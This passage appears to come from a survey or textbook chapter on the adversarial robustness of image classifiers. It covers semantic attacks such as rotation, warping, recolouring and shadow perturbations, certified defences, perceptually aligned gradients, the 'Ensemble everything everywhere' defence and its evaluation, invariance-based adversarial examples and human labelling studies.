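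A network trained to be robust in one norm may even be less robust than an undefended network in another. Pintor and colleagues tested an undefended MNIST network and the one that Mądry and colleagues trained in L∞. The smallest median L∞ distance was 0.134 for the undefended network and 0.330 for the defended one. In the other two norms, the defended network had the smaller distance, at 1.23 against 1.41 in L2 and 2.95 against 5.57 in L1. The two networks also have different architectures, so training may not be the only cause. The short runs of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack gave the opposite result in L2, with a median distance of 1.49 for the undefended network and 4.22 for the defended one.

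## What do norm-bounded tests miss when an image is changed in a meaningful way?

A network can do well under one norm and badly under another, but L0, L1, L2 and L∞ all compare images pixel by pixel. Many ordinary changes, such as brighter light or a slight tilt of the camera, alter nearly every pixel without changing the object, so a test limited to small pixel changes does not include them.

A semantic perturbation is a change described in terms a person would use, such as rotation, colour, lighting or texture. It has the form

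x′ = g(x, θ)

where g is the transformation and θ holds its settings, such as an angle or a shift in hue. The tester limits θ instead of limiting the pixels. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give each setting a permitted range and measure the size of a change by the norm of the settings. The usual pixel test is then a special case, in which θ has one entry per pixel value and g adds them to the image.

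### Brightening a small image

Suppose someone brightens a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image by adding 0.1 to each of its 3,072 colour values, and no value goes above 1 as a result. The picture still shows the same object, but its L2 distance from the original is 0.1 · √3072 = 5.54, eleven times the usual budget of 0.5. Its L∞ distance is 0.1, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

This does not make the brightness test harder than the L∞ test, because a brightness change has a single setting, whereas an L∞ attack can choose 3,072 numbers separately. For example, on a two-pixel image with both pixels at 0.5, the wrong class could trail the correct one by 1 − 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to the pixels. An L∞ attack closes this gap by raising the first pixel by 1/7, about 0.143, and lowering the second by 1/7. Changing the brightness by b makes the gap 1 + b. Since b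 can only lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the gap is always at least 0.5, and no change in brightness fools this network. Each test includes images that the other leaves out, so passing one does not imply passing the other.

### Rotation and translation

Small shifts produce even larger pixel distances. If a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels high, moves sideways by one pixel on a black background, 20 pixels change from white to black and 20 from black to white. The L2 distance is √40, about 6.3, and the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible.

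Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. Because only one angle and two shifts can vary, they could search by brute force, using a grid of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 31 · 5 · 5 = 775 altered versions of each image. They also tried a 200-step gradient search, which raises the network's loss within fixed limits, as PGD does, and so needs no Carlini–Wagner penalty for distance. A third attack, "worst-of-ten", draws ten random combinations of angle and shifts and keeps the one on which the network does worst.

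The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Training | No attack | One random change | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| Adversarial, in L∞ | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
| With random rotations and shifts | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.90 |

Adversarial training in L∞ gave almost no protection. On MNIST it seems to have done harm, since accuracy under the grid search was 26.02% for an ordinary network and 1.20% for an L∞-trained one.

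On the ordinary network, 200 gradient steps did slightly worse than a single random draw. This network has no defence that could be masking its gradients, although earlier sections treated such a result as a sign of masking. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. In L∞, Mądry and colleagues had found peaks of about equal height, so it hardly mattered which one the search reached.

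Neither the black corners that appear when an image rotates nor the parts that move out of the frame explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to each image, wide enough to keep everything in view, and trained a network on these images. The grid still reduced its accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55%.

These errors also matter when there is no attacker. One random rotation and shift lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 32 points, and hand-held cameras routinely produce such changes.

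### Smooth warping

A rotation moves all the pixels together. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) lets each pixel move separately but penalises neighbours that move differently. Each pixel of the new image gets a displacement (Δu, Δv) and takes its value from the displaced position in the original. If that position falls between pixels, the value is a weighted average of the four nearest. At a sharp edge between black and white, a displacement of 0.3 pixels can change a value by 0.3, almost ten times the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10.

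This attack borrows directly from Carlini and Wagner. It minimises

max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 ) + τ · L_flow

The first term is Carlini and Wagner's margin on logits with κ at 0. The second, L_flow, replaces the pixel distance. For each pair of neighbouring pixels, it adds the length of the difference between their displacements, so it is zero when the whole image moves by the same amount and large when neighbours move far apart. In their main experiments, Xiao and colleagues fixed τ at 0.05 instead of searching for the best value, as Carlini and Wagner do for c, and optimised with L-BFGS.

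The attack produced the target label in about 99% of attempts against two undefended CIFAR-10 networks. To check whether the changes were visible, Xiao and colleagues showed people an ImageNet picture next to its warped version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. They chose the warped one 47.01% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.96 points. Random guessing would give 50%, so the warping was hard to see but not quite invisible.

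Against two CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD, the warped images succeeded 49.19% and 31.6% of the time, compared with 21.4% and 13.9% for Carlini–Wagner examples that changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels. These rates probably understate both attacks, because Xiao and colleagues seem to have made the images on undefended networks and then tested whether they transferred to the defended ones. In other tests, direct attacks with the same 8-level limit reduced the accuracy of such networks to about 47%, so they fooled far more images than the Carlini–Wagner attack did here.

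A spatial attack can leave an object's shape unchanged. According to *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), these attacks tend to rearrange pixels within a few regions, whatever the value of τ. Robustness to smooth warping is therefore a separate property from robustness to rotation, even though both attacks move pixels.

### Colour and texture

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, built one attack that recolours a photograph and another that changes its texture. "Unrestricted" means that neither attack has a set limit on how much the pixels can change.

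The colour attack uses a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. It takes the grey version of the image and a few coloured dots, called hints, that specify which colours to use and where. The attack keeps the grey version fixed and adjusts the hints with the Adam optimiser until the classifier returns the target class. To avoid unrealistic colours, such as a purple road, the attack places the initial hints where the colouring network is confident about the right colour. It has more freedom with objects such as umbrellas, which can be almost any colour.

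The texture attack finds an image of the target class that resembles the original, then transfers some of that image's texture to the original by matching statistics on which visual features tend to occur together. Both attacks use cross-entropy for the target class rather than the Carlini–Wagner margin. The texture attack adds this cross-entropy, with a small weight, to a term for the difference in texture. Against three undefended ImageNet networks, the main versions of the two attacks reached their targets on at least 97.9% of images.

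The user study compared how visible the changes were with their pixel distance. People saw an original and an altered picture for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. A score of 0.5 again means they could not tell which was which.

| Attack | Average L∞ distance | Share who chose the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.054 | 0.506 |
| Iterative gradient sign, small budget | 0.051 | 0.497 |
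| Iterative gradient sign, larger budget | 0.21 | 0.355 |
| Texture | 0.198 | 0.433 |
| Colour | 0.425 | 0.476 |

The colour attack changed some pixels by almost half the full range, yet people noticed it less than they noticed pixel noise with half the L∞ distance. An L∞ budget small enough to keep noise invisible therefore also rules out recolouring that people barely notice. Bhattad and colleagues describe 0.476 and 0.433 as averages for their two attacks, but each is the highest score among four versions of the attack. The lowest were 0.427 for colour and 0.406 for texture.

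The experiment tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network only by transfer, using images made on a different, undefended network. The most successful colour version fooled it on 19.4% of images, compared with 17.39% for an undefended network of the same depth, so adversarial training made no visible difference to this attack. It did help against the texture attack, whose highest rate fell from 22.28% to 6.94%. Attacking the defended network directly would probably have produced higher rates for both.

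A less restrained version of the colour attack, which alters the colouring network itself, turned the grey road in a photograph of a car blue. The classifier then labelled the picture a tench, a freshwater fish. The change is easy to see, and the mistake suggests that the classifier had learned to associate a blue background with fish.

### Edits through a generative model

Unlike rotation, changing a hairstyle or the angle of light has no simple formula. A generative model can make these changes. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image, and some directions in the space of codes correspond to a single attribute.

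Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They train an encoder that finds a code z for a given photograph, then look for directions that change one attribute, such as the lighting. The attack is PGD on the code:

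zₖ₊₁ = Π( zₖ + α · ∇ loss(dec(zₖ), y) )

The generator, dec, turns each code back into an image, and the projection Π keeps the code within a distance ε of the original one. The loss is cross-entropy rather than the Carlini–Wagner margin. Wang and colleagues show faces that a recognition network misidentified after changes to the lighting, hairstyle or direction of the head. They use such images for adversarial training on faces and photographs of scenes and objects.

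The attack is still limited by a norm, but the norm measures changes to the code. A distance of 1 in code space doesn't correspond to any fixed visible change, and its effect can differ between generators. The encoder and generator also reproduce the original photograph imperfectly, so the image may change before the attack starts. A fair test should first check that the classifier labels the reproduced image correctly. The same cautions apply to attacks that use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step.

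### A wrong label with a valid certificate

The proof behind a certified defence covers only a specified norm and distance. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) used a method they call the Shadow Attack to produce images that a certified classifier mislabels but still certifies.

The main defence they tested was randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label the classifier gives most often. The larger the share of copies that get this label, the larger the L2 radius within which no change to the image can alter the result. If at least 84% of all possible noisy copies would get the same label, the radius is σ, and at 97.7% it is 2σ.

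The attacker therefore needs an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label. The Shadow Attack looks for one by minimising, for a wrong class ȳ,

average loss over noisy copies of x + δ for ȳ + λ₁ · C(δ) + λ₂ · TV(δ) + λ₃ · D(δ)

C penalises the average change in each colour, TV penalises differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue. The result resembles a soft shadow across the picture. Like the Carlini–Wagner objective, this objective adds a loss for a wrong class to a measure of how much the image has changed, but its measure allows large pixel distances. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image evenly by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 5.54, but TV and D are zero and C is only 0.03.

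The full version of the attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The table gives the mean certified L2 radius.

| Noise σ | CIFAR-10: original images | CIFAR-10: altered images | ImageNet: original images | ImageNet: altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
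| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images received larger radii on average. That holds for all four CIFAR-10 settings but only one of the three ImageNet settings, where they tried just ten wrong classes to save computation.

These results are consistent with the certificates. A certificate with a radius of 0.65 guarantees that every image within 0.65 of the certified image gets the same label, but not that the label is correct. Suppose the original has the right label with a radius of 0.47, and the altered image has a wrong label with a radius of 0.65. No image can lie within both regions, because it would need two labels, so the two images must be at least 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12 apart. The altered image is therefore outside the region that the original's certificate covers. On CIFAR-10, brightening an image by about five levels out of 255 moves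 it a distance of about 1.12.

The attack is a problem for anyone who treats a certificate as a sign that an image is genuine. A deployed classifier receives only the altered image, so it has no original to compare it with.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, a defence with L∞ certificates. With a certified budget of 8/255, its smaller CIFAR-10 networks gave a correct label and a certificate to about 28% of the original images, and a wrong label and a certificate to about 33% of the altered ones. For a budget of 2/255, the paper's text gives an attack success rate of roughly 15%, but its results table implies rates of 46% for the smaller networks and 50% for the larger ones.

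### Are these attacks stronger?

An attack can change an image by a large pixel distance and still search poorly for changes that fool the network. As in norm-bounded tests, a poor search makes the network look more robust than it is. Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search had this problem.

Even a grid search gives only an upper bound on a network's accuracy under these changes. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that an angle can take infinitely many values, so a network that is right at 10° and 12° could still be wrong at 11°. Engstrom and colleagues tested angles 2° apart. Their five shifts, evenly spaced between −3 and 3 pixels, would be −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3, which skips shifts of one and two pixels.

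The tester also chooses the limits on θ. Engstrom and colleagues picked 30° and 3 pixels to keep the images visually similar, and other limits would have given other scores. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 66.17% when the grid included only shifts and 24.71% when it included only rotations. Combining several kinds of change adds further choices and requires a separate check that the correct label still applies.

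Results from different papers are hardly comparable because the attacks were tested under different conditions. The grid of rotations and shifts left an L∞-trained network wrong on 94% of images, while the warping attack succeeded on at most 49% against PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks and recolouring on 19% against its ImageNet network. These figures do not show that rotation is the most dangerous change, because the grid attacked its network directly, accepted any wrong answer, and was credited with images the network already got wrong. The other two attacks aimed for a chosen class, and their images were made on other networks, certainly in one case and apparently in the other. The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks can be very large. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) reports that an older attack, which randomly shifts an image's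 hue and saturation, lowered a network's accuracy by up to 88%. When Bhattad and colleagues used the same attack to aim for chosen classes on ImageNet, it succeeded on 1.20% of images.

### Training on meaningful changes

One defense is to include such changes in training. Adding random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under Engstrom and colleagues' grid from 2.80% to 58.90% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.42% to 32.90% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random settings raised it to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet. Letting the network vote over several randomly moved copies of each image brought the best results to about 82% and 56%.

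Hsiung and colleagues trained networks against combined changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Their attack applies these five changes one after another and adjusts each setting with small gradient steps that raise the cross-entropy. The order also affects the image. If a pixel starts at 0.5, adding 0.1 and then multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.72, while multiplying first gives 0.70. Five changes have 120 possible orders, and the attack searches for a damaging one. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 59.7% with a random order and 44.2% with the order the attack chose.

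The table gives accuracy in per cent when the attack chooses the order of the image changes. The last column adds an L∞ attack as a sixth change.

| Dataset and training | No attack | Five semantic changes | Five changes and L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial in L∞ | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial in a perceptual distance | 82.4 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
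| CIFAR-10, composite | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, adversarial in L∞ | 62.4 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, composite | 60.0 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

On both datasets, the L∞-trained network did less than half as well as the undefended one on the five semantic changes. Its lower accuracy without an attack explains only a small part of this gap. Training a network against norm-bounded attacks can therefore make it more fragile to changes outside that bound.

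Composite training clearly helped, but these scores may be too high because the attack uses gradients to search for the rotation angle, which worked badly for Engstrom and colleagues. On ImageNet, the training helped mostly against attacks that combined several changes. When the attack changed only the hue, the network with composite training scored 51.0% and the undefended one 50.9%.

Testing a network on the same five changes used to train it cannot show how well it handles other changes. To test this, Kang and colleagues proposed a benchmark of attacks not used to train the defence, including artificial fog, artificial snow and distortions from JPEG compression. According to Bhattad and colleagues, the benchmark showed that defences trained on norm-bounded perturbations are "not robust at all" against new types of attack. The network trained in a perceptual distance, which is meant to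 measure how different two images look to a person, also did poorly on changes it had not been trained on. Its designers hoped that its training would carry over to unseen attacks, but it scored 17.5% on the five changes, well below the undefended network.

### Proofs for meaningful changes

Robustness to semantic changes can also be certified. When a change has a finite number of settings, testing the network on every version of an image can prove that it is robust to that change on that image. For example, shifting an image by whole pixels, up to three in each direction, gives only 7 · 7 = 49 versions.

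For continuous settings, Mohapatra and colleagues write the transformation as extra network layers in front of the classifier. The input to the combined network is the setting θ, such as the amount of brightening, and the original image becomes part of the fixed weights. An existing tool for norm-based proofs can then find a range of θ within which the label cannot change. The layers need only simple operations. For example, brightening by b has to keep each value v = x + b between 0 and 1, which the layers can do with

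max(v, 0) − max(v − 1, 0)

For a v of 1.3 this gives 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, as it should.

Converting the brightness limit into an L∞ budget and using the old tool directly would give much weaker guarantees, as the earlier two-pixel example shows. That network tolerates any change in brightness, but an L∞ proof cannot guarantee anything beyond 0.143 because it must also allow for one pixel rising while the other falls. Mohapatra and colleagues report that their certificates cover ranges 100 to 1,000 times as large as those from this conversion. Dividing the range of θ into short intervals and proving each one separately extended the certified ranges by a further 100% to 300%.

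Their experiments used fairly simple networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. A certificate for rotation also covers only rotation.

### Why norm-bounded tests remain useful

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that tests based only on norms may be incomplete and biased. The results for L∞-trained networks support the claim of incompleteness. As evidence of bias, they compared how AutoAttack and two versions of their composite attack, with random and chosen orders, rank the top ten L∞ defences for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. The rank correlations with AutoAttack were 0.36 and 0.38, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only ten networks, correlations this low could be due to chance. The two versions of the composite attack agreed even less with each other, at 0.16. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AutoAttack gives the wrong ranking, since the composite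 attack doesn't give a stable one either.

Engstrom and colleagues explain that norms became the convention because nobody has a precise definition of visual similarity. A small norm budget defines a set of changes that should be harmless, though it omits many other harmless changes. Anyone can check whether an altered image belongs to this set by subtracting the original and computing the norm of the difference, without a user study or a particular image generator. Laboratories that state the same norm and budget are testing the same property, which is why the public leaderboards and most certificates use norms.

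The precise limit also makes a failure hard to dispute. If a network misclassifies an image after a change of 8 levels that people can hardly see, it is not robust by any reasonable definition. But if it fails when the image is rotated by 30°, its designer can argue that 20° would have been a fairer limit.

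## If the change that fools a network looks meaningful, is the network robust?

People can also judge a network by looking at the perturbations that fool it. These usually look like noise when the network is an ordinary one, but they often make the image look more like the wrong class when the network was adversarially trained. Some researchers infer that an adversarially trained network relies on the features people use and is therefore robust.

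### Where the observation comes from

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, ran PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained networks and compared the resulting images. The images made against ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those made against adversarially trained networks could often pass for members of another class. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks also followed edges and other visible features, but those of the ordinary networks had no visible pattern.

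The same paper illustrates a possible reason with a simple model. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the many weak features is the label times a small number, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and a multiplier of 0.03, their average is 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time, but it is wrong about 99.9% of the time if an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label. The shift barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training should therefore move a network away from weak features, which look like noise to people, and towards strong ones.

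Most of the images in the comparison had much larger perturbations than those used in training. For CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 4.7, 15 times the training budget of 0.314. For a reduced version of ImageNet, it was 40 instead of 1. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that changes of this size can alter the true class. Their pictures therefore show the result of a search that allows large changes, which may look quite different from the smallest perturbation that fools the network.

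In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran many attacks on each digit and kept the adversarial example with the smallest L2 perturbation. For the L∞-trained network from Mądry and colleagues, the changes were clearly visible but made little sense to people. The median L2 size of these changes was 1.4, about a third of the budget of 4 in Tsipras and colleagues' MNIST pictures, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

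Schott and colleagues would call MNIST solved only when a network has an accuracy of at least 99% and its adversarial examples look as if they could belong to either class. Their own classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), has a separate generative model for each digit. It searches each model for an image that resembles the input, then returns the digit whose model fits the input best. Many of its L2 adversarial examples looked like borderline cases between two digits, and the median L2 distance was 2.3. But at an L∞ budget of 0.3, attacks reduced its accuracy to 8%, compared with 88% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. A network whose adversarial examples look meaningful in one norm may therefore not be robust in another.

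### Does the inference work in reverse?

Tsipras and colleagues observed that robust networks have meaningful perturbations. Treating meaningful perturbations as evidence of robustness assumes the converse, that networks with meaningful perturbations are robust, which could be false even if the observation always holds.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, provide the best evidence that networks with meaningful gradients are robust. They trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and these classifiers became significantly more robust. Robustness increased as the gradients aligned better with human perception. This supports the claim for networks trained this way, but a network can acquire meaningful gradients by other means.

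The relationship also fails at high levels of robustness, where a more robust network can have less meaningful gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured how closely the gradients of CIFAR-10 networks resembled an independent estimate of the direction that makes an image more typical of the data. The resemblance increased with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined.

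*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about robust networks seeing as people do rest mostly on visualisations. But pictures can also look meaningful when the network has no defence. For example, the less restrained colour attack from Bhattad and colleagues often used colours typical of the target class, such as green for a golf cart.

### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

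In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) state the converse as their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis": if attacks on a model typically produce changes that people can interpret, the model will be robust. They built a defence to support it.

The defence makes copies of each image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, adds random noise and small shifts, and gives all the copies to the network together. It also attaches a separate small classifier to each of many of the network's layers, because an attack on the final answer often leaves earlier layers unaffected. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' answers.

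Suppose the attack has fooled only the third of three layers, and the layers give "dog" and "cat" logits of (4, 1), (5, 3) and (0, 20). The averages are 3 and 8, so averaging would return "cat". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's largest logit, which gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts each class's largest value across the layers, which is 0 for both. Finally, it takes the middle value for each class, 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat", and returns "dog". For the layers of a single network, the defence takes the third-highest value instead of the middle one.

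Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three of their networks and, without adversarial training, reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Attacks on the defence also produced recognisable features of the target class.

Another result in the same paper weakens the hypothesis. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions, attacks on ordinary pretrained classifiers also produced interpretable images. A perturbation can therefore look meaningful because of how the attack builds it, even if the network is not robust.

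In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking. The random noise made the loss jump between nearby images, and CrossMax hid useful gradients. They therefore attacked a copy of the network that averages the layers' predictions, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on 100 test images for a single network trained with the official code.

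| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the averaging copy | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more averaging, adjusted steps and a hinge loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result per image, including a similar APGD attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

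The hinge loss is the same type of loss as Carlini and Wagner's margin on logits. With only 100 images, chance could move the final figures by several points, but it can't explain a fall from 61.8% to 10.9%. The test didn't include the larger combination behind the 72% claim, because its creators had not released it.

The first version of this evaluation reported a robust accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its budget. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of up to 8 levels from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The largest change was about 16 levels after two rounds and could reach 160 after twenty. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy only if its images stay within the budget,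 so this error made the defence look weaker than it was. Zhang and colleagues corrected it, and now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

In the same note, Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' 13.6% for a smaller version, and is still less than half the original 48%.

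The corrected attack still produced some meaningful perturbations, for example when it made the network label a cat as a dog, but others had no obvious meaning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness. They cite ME-Net as a precedent because it also had interpretable gradients but had low accuracy under an adaptive attack.

A picture of a perturbation shows one direction in which the network's answer changes, while robustness depends on all of them. Suppose an attacker can turn a "cat" into a "dog" either by redrawing the ears, which takes a change of 30 levels, or by adding a faint pattern of 4 levels. If the defence hides the gradient that leads to the pattern, the attack will redraw the ears. That change looks meaningful, but the network is still vulnerable at the usual limit of 8 levels because the faint pattern still fools it.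 Meaningful perturbations are therefore good evidence that a network uses some of the features people use, but poor evidence that it uses only those.

### When the answer should have changed

A network can also be too stable. One that returns "7" for every image is useless, even though no perturbation can change its answer. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) study a less extreme version of this failure, in which a perturbation changes an image's true class but not the network's answer. They call such images invariance-based adversarial examples. They are the opposite of the adversarial examples in earlier sections, where the network's answer changes but the true class stays the same.

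One simple MNIST defence turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before the network classifies the image. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, so small changes have no effect. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding a stroke at a brightness of 0.45, a person can see the 4, while the defence erases the stroke and the network still classifies the image as a 1.

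To test other networks, Jacobsen and colleagues altered digits without using any particular network. For each digit, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits until they found a close match. For the L0 changes, they copied only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to change the digit, about 26 pixels on average. For the L∞ changes, they moved each pixel towards the matching image by at most 0.3.

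They then showed altered and unaltered digits to 40 people. The L0 changes led people to give the digit a new label in 55% of cases, and the L∞ changes did so in 21%. These rates are apparently based on the most common answer. When at least 70% of the people had to agree on the new label, the rates were 48% and 14%.

An undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the successful L0 images, ABS on 58%, and a defence designed for L0 on only 38%. The undefended network and almost all the defended ones agreed with people on 0% of the successful L∞ images. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that training for robustness makes networks more vulnerable to such changes. The result for the L0 defence supports this, but the results for ABS and for L∞ do not.

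A follow-up paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), has stronger evidence. It tests a certified MNIST network, which is proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. When the researchers altered digits by hand within this limit, people changed their label in 88% of cases, and the network's label matched people's in only 12%. An automated attack changed people's labels in 37% of cases, and the network's label matched theirs in 60%. These match rates are roughly what one would expect from a network that always keeps its original answer, which is what the proof guarantees. The proof is valid, but the answer it guarantees is wrong for many of the altered images.

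### Too small for some changes and too large for others

Choosing a better budget doesn't always solve the problem. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball". An imperceptible change to it has an L2 size of 24.3, while a change that removes the ball and leaves a strawberry is smaller, at 23.2.

A test with an L2 budget of 23 excludes the imperceptible change, so a network can pass the test and still fail on that change. A test with a budget of 24.3 includes both changes, so a network that passes must return "tennis ball" even when the ball is gone. No L2 budget includes the imperceptible change without also including the one that removes the ball. Jacobsen and colleagues admit that the example is ambiguous because the photograph contains two objects.

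Tramèr and colleagues state the argument in a form that applies to any distance measure. Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's true class. If some harmless change is larger than ε*, any budget large enough to include it also includes a change that should alter the network's answer. The value of ε* also differs between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a budget that suits one digit can be too large for another.

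At present, this is mostly a problem for datasets on which networks can withstand large changes. The usual L2 budget for ImageNet is 3.0, far smaller than the changes in the tennis-ball example.

### How well people do on attacked images

The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, may be too large for some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered test images that the network got wrong, and rated their confidence in each label as high or low.

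On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of these images, or 1,675. If they also labeled the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly without error, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000, or 90.46%. The same calculation gives GPT-4 an accuracy of 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

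The best score to aim for is therefore below 100%. A network that labeled images as people do would normally be marked wrong on the 727 invalid images, so it could score at most about 93%. To score higher, a network would have to return the original label for images in which people no longer see the original object, which could be a sign of excessive invariance.

Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit through a separate calculation. They measured how robustness improves with larger networks and with more and better training data, then extended the trend, which levelled off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, almost a billion times the number used to train their best network (just over 10²¹). Extending a trend that far gives weak evidence for an exact limit.

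The human figure is also uncertain, partly because all three people belonged to the research team. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, which implies that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the missing 10 points therefore come from small, unclear photographs and not from the attack. But an attack designed to find people's mistakes instead of the network's would probably lower their score further, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness in the sense used for networks.

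Bartoldson and colleagues cite another test on people, a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that adversarial images fool people more easily if the attacked network is robust. This supports Tsipras and colleagues' original observation, with people's answers as evidence instead of pictures.

Fort's 2025 note describes a more informal check, in which he showed a lecture audience two images and a short list of possible classes. Both images had been changed within the budget of 8/255 and had fooled his defence. The audience mostly made the same choices as the network, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. Fort argues that tests should not count such cases as failures of the network. The argument is reasonable, but two images and a short list of answers can't show how common these cases are.

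### Distances that imitate human perception

A tester could replace the pixel norm with a distance that is closer to human judgement. A well-known example is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal values at several layers:

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ average over positions of ‖wₗ · (aₗ(x) − aₗ(x′))‖²

Here aₗ(x) stands for the internal values at layer l, scaled to a standard length. The weights wₗ are chosen to match people's judgements about which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. Because the deeper layers respond to shapes and textures, a small shift of the whole image can count for less in LPIPS than in L2.

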